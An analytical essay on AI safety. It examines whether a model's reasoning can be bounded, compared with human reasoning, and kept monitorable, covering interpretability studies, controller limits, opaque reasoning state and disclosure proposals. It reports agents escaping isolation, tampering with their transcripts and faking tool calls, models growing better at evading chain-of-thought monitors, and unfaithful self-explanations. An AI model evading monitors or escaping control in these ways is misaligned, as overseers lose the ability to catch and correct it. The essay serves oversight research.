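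In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three mid-sized models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. An adult with a pencil would do far better than GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B, so those two models fail the first standard unless the reference human is a child or is working very quickly.

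All three models had more trouble with larger numbers, as people do, but this is weak evidence of a shared method because many methods could become less reliable as the numbers grow. Individual mistakes can also mislead. When the related model Llama 3 8B gets a sum wrong, its answer tends to share most of its digits with the right one, even if the two are far apart in value. An answer of 85 looks like a forgotten carry, but a model could produce it without carrying.

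Centaur, a language model described in *Nature* in 2025, is a much larger attempt to match human answers. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues made it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In nearly all of these experiments, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than specialised psychological models did. It also did well on some experiments with new cover stories or changed rules. Fine-tuning made its internal activity better at predicting human brain activity too.

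Critics then tested Centaur on tasks further from its training data. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers found that it could recall up to 256 digits, when people usually manage about seven, and that it could be made to give reaction times of one millisecond. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced a task's instructions with an order to give the same response every time. A person would obey, but Centaur still tended to choose answers that fitted the original task. When other critics let Centaur generate whole series of choices by itself, its behaviour diverged from people's, even though it predicted single choices well when given the person's earlier choices.

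Centaur can still be useful for predicting behaviour in experiments like those it trained on. But a reviewer who relies on human-likeness for safety needs the likeness to hold in situations where nobody has collected human data, and matching human answers in familiar situations doesn't establish that.

### The same stated reasons

A developer can apply the second standard by asking people and the model to explain their answers, mixing the explanations without labels, and having judges decide whether each one uses the concept the task was meant to test.

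ConceptARC, a set of puzzles from Melanie Mitchell's research group, uses coloured grids like those in ARC, but each puzzle tests a simple concept, such as top and bottom or inside and outside. In 2025, the group asked models to state their rule in words as well as produce the final grid. Some models that received the grids as text produced correct grids as often as people did, but their rules captured the intended concepts much less often than people's did. Even the best models often relied on surface patterns.

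Suppose the intended rule is to remove the top object, and the top object in every example is red. A model that removes red objects will get the right answer until the top object is a different color. We can detect this mistake from the rule the model states, but not from its accuracy score on those examples. Accuracy can also understate how well a model grasps a concept. When the models received the puzzles as images, their accuracy fell sharply, but they often stated the right rule and failed to apply it.

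A stated reason can also be human in kind and have little to do with how the model found its answer. Anthropic researchers showed this in 2025 by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 in a forward pass. One set of internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to concepts) estimated the approximate size of the total. In parallel, another set computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

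The model's explanation of how it did a sum would pass a blind comparison with a schoolchild's, even though it doesn't match how the model computed the answer. This mismatch needn't involve intent to deceive, because the model learned from human text how people explain sums, while training for prediction separately gave it a way to compute them.

People have the same weakness to some extent. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers asked to choose the best of four pairs of stockings tended to pick the pair on the far right. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers said they had chosen on quality, and almost none accepted that position had influenced them. A statistician's account of why she rejected a trial may therefore be wrong too, so a model that gives the same reasons might be matching her rationalisation.

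Reasons written before an answer are easier to test than reasons given afterwards. If a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" in its chain of thought, later passes can use those words. A developer can change 15 to 14, leave the carried 1 in place, and let the model continue. If the answer changes from 95 to 94, the written working affects the result. If it stays at 95, the model may have corrected the mistake or computed the sum without using the written working. Distinguishing these requires further tests, such as putting the mistake in a sum too hard for the model to do in one pass.

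### The same internal method

The third standard requires evidence from inside the network. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that all three of their models represent a number roughly as a position on a line combined with positions on four circles, like the hands of clocks that go round once every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For a number *a*, this representation uses the value *a* itself and the pair

cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*)

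for each period *T*, which makes nine values in all. A line combined with one circle gives a helix, like a spiral staircase, so the paper calls the whole structure a generalised helix.

To add two numbers, the models appear to turn the hands by the sum of the two angles. The table shows this calculation for 36 + 59.

| Numbers in a full turn | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, without full turns | What it indicates |
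|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The answer is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |

The hundred-number clock would be enough if the model could read it exactly. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error would give 94 or 96 instead of 95. They are 36° apart on the ten-number clock, which makes the final digit much easier to get right.

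The helix's fit to the internal data could be a coincidence, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether GPT-J uses the helix. They ran the model on one sum, saved its internal state at the first number, and inserted that state while the model was working on a different sum. This pushed the model towards the answer to the original sum. They then repeated the test, replacing the saved state with one predicted by their helix formula. At its strongest, the predicted state had about 86% of the effect of the real one, compared with 37% for a state predicted by a polynomial curve. Removing only the helix from the state harmed addition about as much as removing the entire state.

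They also found where in GPT-J the main stages happen. Attention mostly in layers 9 to 14 brings the two numbers together. Feed-forward parts in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the answer, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into a token. But the researchers couldn't find the exact operation that combines the angles. They suspect that the network uses trigonometric identities such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

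The answer's helix also mattered less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, so Llama may combine this method with others. Researchers can therefore draw the wrong conclusion even from a detailed internal test if they find one method and assume it is the only one.

It is hard to say whether this method is human. Unlike the procedure taught in schools, it doesn't carry a 1, but some people don't carry either. They add 36 and 59 by adding 60 to 36 and subtracting one. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the clocks to decimal digits, which also track a number in cycles of ten and a hundred. At that level of description, a person and the model both find the last digit and the approximate size. In more detail, the person manipulates symbols while the model rotates vectors. Under Conjecture's proposal, the details underneath don't matter as long as the abstraction holds, but a developer must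 still specify the abstraction to test this.

Models also use arithmetic where many people wouldn't. *A Geometric Calculator*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of neural networks, describes how Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, all in one forward pass. A person might count through the months or picture them in a circle. The model's method is unusual, but anyone can follow it once somebody has described it.

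Other cases look more human. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and abnormal liver results, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. It had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question never mentioned. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested decreased appetite instead, which would suggest a gallbladder problem, another diagnosis it had been representing. A doctor might reason in much the same way. In a different case, about a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the model suggested asking about chest pain, and the researchers couldn't tell whether it was comparing diagnoses. They describe the traces as partial and warn that many other features were active.

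At a more general level, people and models may also organise information similarly. According to global workspace theory, the human mind has many specialised processes running at once, and a small amount of information at a time becomes available to all of them. Researchers reported in 2026 that language models may have something comparable. If so, reviewers might learn a lot by looking at what enters a model's workspace. But having a workspace wouldn't show that a particular step is human in kind, because a person uses the same workspace whether they carry the 1 or round up to 60.

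### Whether the method has to be human

The safety argument for human-like steps is that people know how human reasoning tends to fail. But people can also know how a step will fail when it isn't human-like. An ordinary computer processor adds in binary, which hardly anyone does in their head, yet people rightly trust it more than a tired clerk because engineers know its method and can say in advance which sums it can't handle.

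Small neural networks can sometimes be equally predictable. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) analysed a transformer that had learned its own way of adding. The analysis predicted that the model would do badly on a rare type of sum, and an experiment confirmed this. *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024) sets a standard for trusting such a model. People should understand its algorithm, which doesn't have to be a human one, and test the edge cases, and its accuracy should reach 99.9999%.

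Knowing an alien method can even reveal errors that people wouldn't expect. When a model writes a sum one digit at a time from left to right, it has to write the 9 in 95 before the result of 6 + 9. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) found in *The Lookahead Limitation* that models look just one digit ahead for a carry. This usually works when adding two numbers. But in 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so whether they carry depends on the units, which are too far ahead for the model to consider when it writes the hundreds digit.

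In a sum of two numbers with random digits, the next column adds up to exactly 9 in 10% of cases, so the heuristic rarely leaves the carry uncertain. With four numbers, up to 3 can carry in from the right, so the carry is uncertain whenever the column total ends in 7, 8 or 9, which happens 30% of the time. This fits Baeumel and colleagues' finding that the heuristic fails when there are several numbers to add. A person who starts with the units never has this problem, so a reviewer who expected human mistakes and didn't know the heuristic would test the wrong sums.

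Addition is an easy case because it has an exact definition and anyone can check the answer. Whether the iron trial is convincing has no exact definition or easy check, and nobody can list all the ways a verdict might go wrong. Human-likeness is more valuable here because people have long experience of how other people misjudge evidence. But that experience applies to a model only if the model resembles people in cases that nobody has tested. Centaur and Haiku's explanation show that matching human answers or reasons does little to ensure this. The resemblance would have to extend to the parts of the internal method that cause mistakes. Even then, reviewers often miss some familiar human failures, such as skilful lying.

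Conjecture's second condition, that no computation is left unaccounted for, is therefore more important for safety than the first. A step that reaches human conclusions for apparently human reasons could still contain a hidden goal if much of its computation is unexplained, whereas a fully explained step could not, however strange its method. The second condition is much harder to meet than the research on addition may suggest. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formulas for GPT-J's most important neurons preserved about 75% of the real neurons' performance. The unexplained remainder hardly matters for a sum, because anyone can check the answer, but in a verdict on a trial it could include the wording's effect on the model.

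A developer can test for that reaction without settling whether the method is human. They can remove the control group from a well-designed trial report and check that the verdict changes, then rewrite the original report in the style of a weak trial and check that the verdict stays the same. If 300 independent tests produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate on similar reports is below 1%. This is good evidence that the model relies on the trial's design in ordinary cases. It can't rule out a failure that occurs once in a million reports, or one that appears only when the model detects that it is no longer being tested. Ruling out those failures would require a nearly complete account of what the model computes, and researchers don't have one even for GPT-J's addition.

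## Enforcing the bound and checking a specification

Nobody can yet account for everything a component computes, but a developer can still restrict it. The restrictions come from software around the model, the network's design, training and outside inspection, and some hold much more firmly than others.

Suppose a component checks one claim against a 1,000-word extract from a trial report. Its developer says each model call does no more work than a graduate could do in ten minutes with paper and a calculator. The call has no other tools and may write at most 1,000 tokens of reasoning.

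### What software can guarantee

A separate program, the controller, sends the component its text and collects the verdict. It can refuse any input over 1,600 tokens, a limit that leaves room for the extract, the claim and some instructions. It can also stop the model at the thousandth reasoning token, discard everything after each call, and reject every tool request except a sum for the calculator. The controller counts the tokens, so nothing the model writes can alter the count.

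These limits are exact, but they cover only what passes through the controller. A developer who rents a model from another company may not see everything that reaches it. The programmer Simon Willison describes a test set-up in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra kept "opaque reasoning state" from one request to the next. That state may be ordinary text that OpenAI hides from customers rather than internal vectors. Either way, a customer who assumed that each request started afresh would be wrong. Enforcing a bound on a rented model therefore requires a setting that turns such memory off, or at least the provider's assurance that there is none.

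Software limits also fail if the model can get round the software. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, points out that the agents tampered with their own transcripts and faked tool calls. If the model can edit its transcript, a reviewer learns very little by counting the calculator requests in it. The controller has to log those requests itself, on a machine the model can't reach.

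According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), since the incident the company has trained its frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes and virtual machines, and has cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape. A component that can only request sums can do far less than those agents could, so its tool limits should be much easier to enforce.

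### Why a fixed cap does not fix the size

A token cap limits how much a model writes, but a stronger model gets more done in the same number of tokens. The no-CoT tests show this because every model in them was allowed zero reasoning tokens. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, Astra solved 77% of the competition mathematics problems, while GPT-5.5 had solved 39%. On the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles, the score rose from 1% to 55%.

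If the developer had tested the 1,000-token cap with GPT-5.5 in the spring and switched to Astra in September, the specification would be the same, but the evidence for it would still be about GPT-5.5. Developers therefore have to measure the step again for every new model. They should also measure it again after further training or a change to the prompt or the number of loops.

Token length also varies between models. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. For illustration, a cap of 1,000 tokens might allow 750 words from one model and 600 from another. Stating the cap in both words and tokens makes sense, because the word count determines how much a reviewer reads and the token count determines how many forward passes the model gets.

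Remeasuring takes fairly little work at first. Ward and colleagues say their tests need little computing power, and researchers can reuse the human times because they don't depend on the model. It takes more work once the tasks become too easy for a model, as ten benchmarks did for Astra. Timing three graduates on each of 50 new one-hour tasks would take 150 hours of their work, and those tasks might be too easy for the next model.

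### Limits from architecture and training

A developer can choose a network that carries no internal vectors from the end of one forward pass to the start of the next, which keeps every hidden chain of computation within a single pass. Anyone with the design can confirm this before training begins. The guarantee limits only the length of the chain, not recall, parallel search or work the model has learned to do within a pass.

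Some changes can weaken the guarantee without making the network much deeper. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that agents that share parts of their caches, the stored vectors that attention reads, could pass each other information that nobody can read. Sheffield and colleagues add that a shallow model trained on a deep model's output might inherit abilities it couldn't have learned alone. They ask companies to say when they train models this way.

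Training choices give the weakest guarantee. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what its chain of thought looks like. Both abilities make a model harder to monitor. Better next-token prediction and some architecture changes improved the first, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase the second. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. According to Inc. Russia, models with more control over their reasoning text were no better at evading monitors in some tests.

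Training that rewards only final outcomes can weaken any of these limits, because it favours whatever gets the answer right, including doing some of the work where a reader can't see it. The written reasoning could also contain information that a reader doesn't notice, although eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI has found no evidence of this in Astra.

Developers can make a model's reasoning more likely to be readable. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* mentions rewording the reasoning during training, so that the model can't come to rely on private phrases, and DeepSeek's efforts to make its R1 model's reasoning more readable. Even with such measures, someone has to test the finished model.

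In November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed a different kind of limit, based partly on *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The logarithm of perplexity is the model's average surprisal per token. Models that predict text better also do more silent reasoning, so a floor on perplexity would indirectly limit how much reasoning a model can do in one forward pass. Developers would agree not to cross certain values until they reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

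OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for its models, measured on a fixed sample of company code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for when models began to consistently solve long-standing mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but can't predict what they will be.

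Davidmanheim objects that the figures aren't comparable between companies. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total surprisal of 120. The model that cuts the passage into 130 tokens averages 0.92 per token, and the one that cuts it into 170 averages 0.71, which looks much more advanced. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but it still wouldn't show how many minutes of human work fit into a pass at 0.70, so a perplexity limit can't replace the timed tests.

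### Outside inspection and what developers disclose

Redwood Research wants AI companies to do the following:

- report the opaque serial depth of their models, with outside verification, including internal models at least as capable as the best public ones of six months earlier
- show outside experts the unredacted results of monitorability tests and let them run their own, for instance every six months
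- publish a policy on designs that would allow much more latent reasoning, with the evidence that would justify using one.

The verifiers wouldn't need to see the designs. Redwood thinks interviews with employees could be enough, if employees could also report false statements to the verifiers. A company could state its model's depth as a multiple of an open model's, such as "twice Gemma 3 27B", which would reveal little about how it built the network.

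In the proposed stress tests, a model gets an ordinary job and a harmful side task, and tries to finish both without a monitor catching it. The testers start with a simple prompt, then improve it, and finally train the model to evade the monitor. The training guards against a model that deliberately does badly when it recognises a test.

Inspection of this kind depends on what employees feel free to say. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes how OpenAI dismissed three safety employees who had raised concerns about monitorability, around the start of October 2026. One of them, Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising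 safety concerns. Outsiders can't determine which account is right, but an inspection that relies on interviews will work poorly unless employees know in advance what they may tell the inspector.

The UK AI Security Institute had already warned that oversight might get harder. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) draws on 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities. It examines what overseers can learn from a model's behaviour, written reasoning, internal activity, memory and training for honesty. It concludes that the foundations of current oversight will probably erode without effective intervention. It recommends that developers track and report such changes, design systems that people can still oversee, and invest in other methods as fallbacks.

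Much of that report rests on expert opinion, but OpenAI's own results soon supported the same conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers monitorability at length, including ordinary and adversarial tests and an evaluation by the UK institute. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of output. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the next version was even better at evading monitors in some tests.

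OpenAI deserves credit for publishing results that make its product look worse, but it has been less open about causes. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports OpenAI's claim that the decline came from greater capability, not recurrent depth, but expresses doubt that capability explains all of it. Pachocki's statement comparing Astra's depth with GPT-4's also includes no number that outsiders can check.

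*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: whether the reasoning reads naturally, whether it is faithful, how often monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the reasoning helps monitors. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) explains that under the EU's code of practice, monitorability reports are filed with the AI Office, the EU's regulator, and are no longer just voluntary public disclosures.

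Publishing the reasoning itself is more contentious. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from an industry body, doesn't recommend it, because developers might then clean up the text to suit the public. Giving auditors confidential access would avoid much of the pressure to do so.

### What the limits cost

Keeping a model's reasoning steps small can take far more computation than keeping its reasoning readable. To check 100 claims against a 20,000-word report, one large call could read the report once, which is about 27,000 tokens. The small component would have to compare each claim with each of 20 extracts, which takes 2,000 calls and 3.2 million tokens of reading, about 120 times as many. A search step that picks the likeliest extract for each claim would cut this to 100 calls, but the checker would then see only the evidence that the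 search step selected.

Fresh contexts can also reduce a system's performance. With the standard test software, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, for $26,000. Willison reports that it scored 99.9% for $19,000 with OpenAI's software, which kept the reasoning state between requests. That software also compressed long conversations, so keeping the reasoning state may not explain the whole difference. Even so, few companies would willingly give up an improvement like that in a commercial product.

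Avoiding looped networks seems to sacrifice much less performance. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes an estimate that running a block of layers twice makes a model perform like one with 1.38 times as many parameters. A developer could train that larger model instead. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the extra compute equals two to five months of growth, depending on whether the larger model also gets more data. The looped model also does extra computation for every token, so the real advantage of looping is probably smaller. These estimates don't apply to latent reasoning across thousands of passes, which might eventually bring much greater gains.

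A few months can still matter to a company in a race. Fortune notes that recurrent depth reduces the computing power needed for each prompt, at a time when many businesses complain about the price of the best models. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls the cost of staying readable the "monitorability tax". Developers might all prefer that everyone pay it, but each fears paying alone. The Frontier Model Forum recommends architectures that need written reasoning "all else equal", which gives no guidance to a company whose rival has just become cheaper by dropping written reasoning.

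There is a good case that the cost is acceptable. For years, developers have gained more from letting models write longer than from making networks deeper, so a limit on depth forbids something they have mostly managed without. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs, so a developer paying this cost also gets a better chance of catching its own model misbehaving. Inc. Russia describes an earlier OpenAI finding that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power.

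That exchange has limits. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* argues that simply training a small model to reason at length is unlikely to work, and reports early results from a network that varies how much hidden computation it uses. OpenAI already accepts a different tradeoff for safety. It says it has paused training and held back a model, and that its requirements slow its releases.

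*On keeping chains of thought monitorable* suggests that voluntary commitments could work if they burden companies fairly little. IAPS would add domestic rules and international agreements if the burden is larger. People disagree about what such a commitment should cover. In *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (neuralese means latent reasoning), one contributor argues that monitorability tests alone would overestimate safety and that companies should also commit to an architecture. Committing to both seems better, since an architectural limit on depth doesn't catch illegible writing, and a monitorability test misses abilities that the model didn't show during testing.

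### One specification, row by row

Suppose the developer builds the claim-checker on the 60-layer open network used earlier to illustrate depth. It must label each claim "supported", "contradicted" or "not addressed", and copy out the sentence that decides the label, so that it can't score well by guessing. The test sizes and results in this table are illustrative, but the depth figures are not.

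| Part of the specification | Test | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: the job | Give 50 graduates typical claims | At least 45 finish correctly in ten minutes | Pass: 47 |
| Time: the capacity | Give the component checks that take graduates 5 to 80 minutes | At most 5% success on 40-minute checks | Fail: 70% |
| Input | Examine the controller's log | Never over 1,600 tokens; nothing kept between calls | Pass |
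| Aids | Make 500 attempts to reach other tools | None succeeds | Pass |
| Depth | Count operations from the published design | NLS depth below 17,000 | Pass: 4,620 |
| Knowledge | Change a familiar fact in each of 300 extracts | Verdict follows the extract every time | Fail: 291 |
| Kind | Compare errors with graduates' and trace the internal method | Similar errors, and no unexplained computation | No result possible |

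Reading the extract takes a graduate about four minutes, which leaves six for thinking and a few sums, so the job is about the right size. Timing people on it is straightforward. For the component's capacity, though, the pass mark conflicts with usefulness. A useful checker should handle at least 95% of five-minute claims. If success falls with task length as in the time-horizon model with a slope of 1, its 50% horizon must then be at least 95 minutes, and it will succeed on at least 70% of 40-minute checks. Lowering that to 5% would require a horizon of about two minutes, and the checker would then fail on 70% of the five-minute claims it was built for.

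A steeper slope would reduce the conflict without removing it. At a slope of 2, a component that handles 95% of five-minute claims still succeeds on about 23% of 40-minute ones. So a component that is reliable on ten-minute tasks can nearly always do more than ten minutes of work. Astra would probably break the limit before writing the first of its 1,000 tokens.

The input and aids rows pass because ordinary code enforces them and a reviewer can read that code. If none of 500 attempts to reach another tool succeeds, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of similar attempts would succeed. A cleverer attempt might still work, so reading the code is better evidence than the count. On a rented model, the input row would have no result until the provider confirmed that it adds nothing to the input and keeps nothing.

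**Depth.** The whole call fits into a context of 4,096 tokens, which brings the network's depth down slightly, to 4,620. The pass mark of 17,000 is the greatest depth that Sheffield and colleagues found in open models that reason in writing, and nobody has shown that a network below it can't plan. In *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, Joey Yudelson roughly estimates that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in one set of tests. A network at the pass mark would be 3.7 times as deep as this one. Outsiders can't fill in this row for a closed model such as Astra.

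The component has read thousands of times more than a graduate, so it can't meet a requirement to know only what a graduate knows. It is more useful to test whether the extra knowledge affects its verdicts. If an altered extract states that iron lowered ferritin and the claim is that iron raises it, the right verdict is "contradicted". In nine of the 300 cases, the component relied on prior knowledge instead of the extract. Graduates would sometimes do the same, so the developer should test them too before deciding that 3% is unacceptable. A second call could catch many of these errors by checking whether the copied sentence supports the verdict.

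**Kind.** A developer can compare the component's mistakes with the graduates' and check that its verdicts depend on the facts in an extract, not its style. Passing both tests would be evidence only about the sort of extract tested. No one can currently test the remaining condition, that no computation goes unexplained, on a network of this size.

The developer's claim that each call contains no more than ten minutes of a graduate's thinking therefore fails. The developer can still make the narrower claim that each call gets a job a graduate can do in ten minutes, with the same text and aids, and runs on a network no deeper than existing open models. That is enough to justify using the component where a wrong verdict does little harm and someone can look up the sentence it copied, but a reviewer can't skip that check on the grounds that the step is too small to hide anything.
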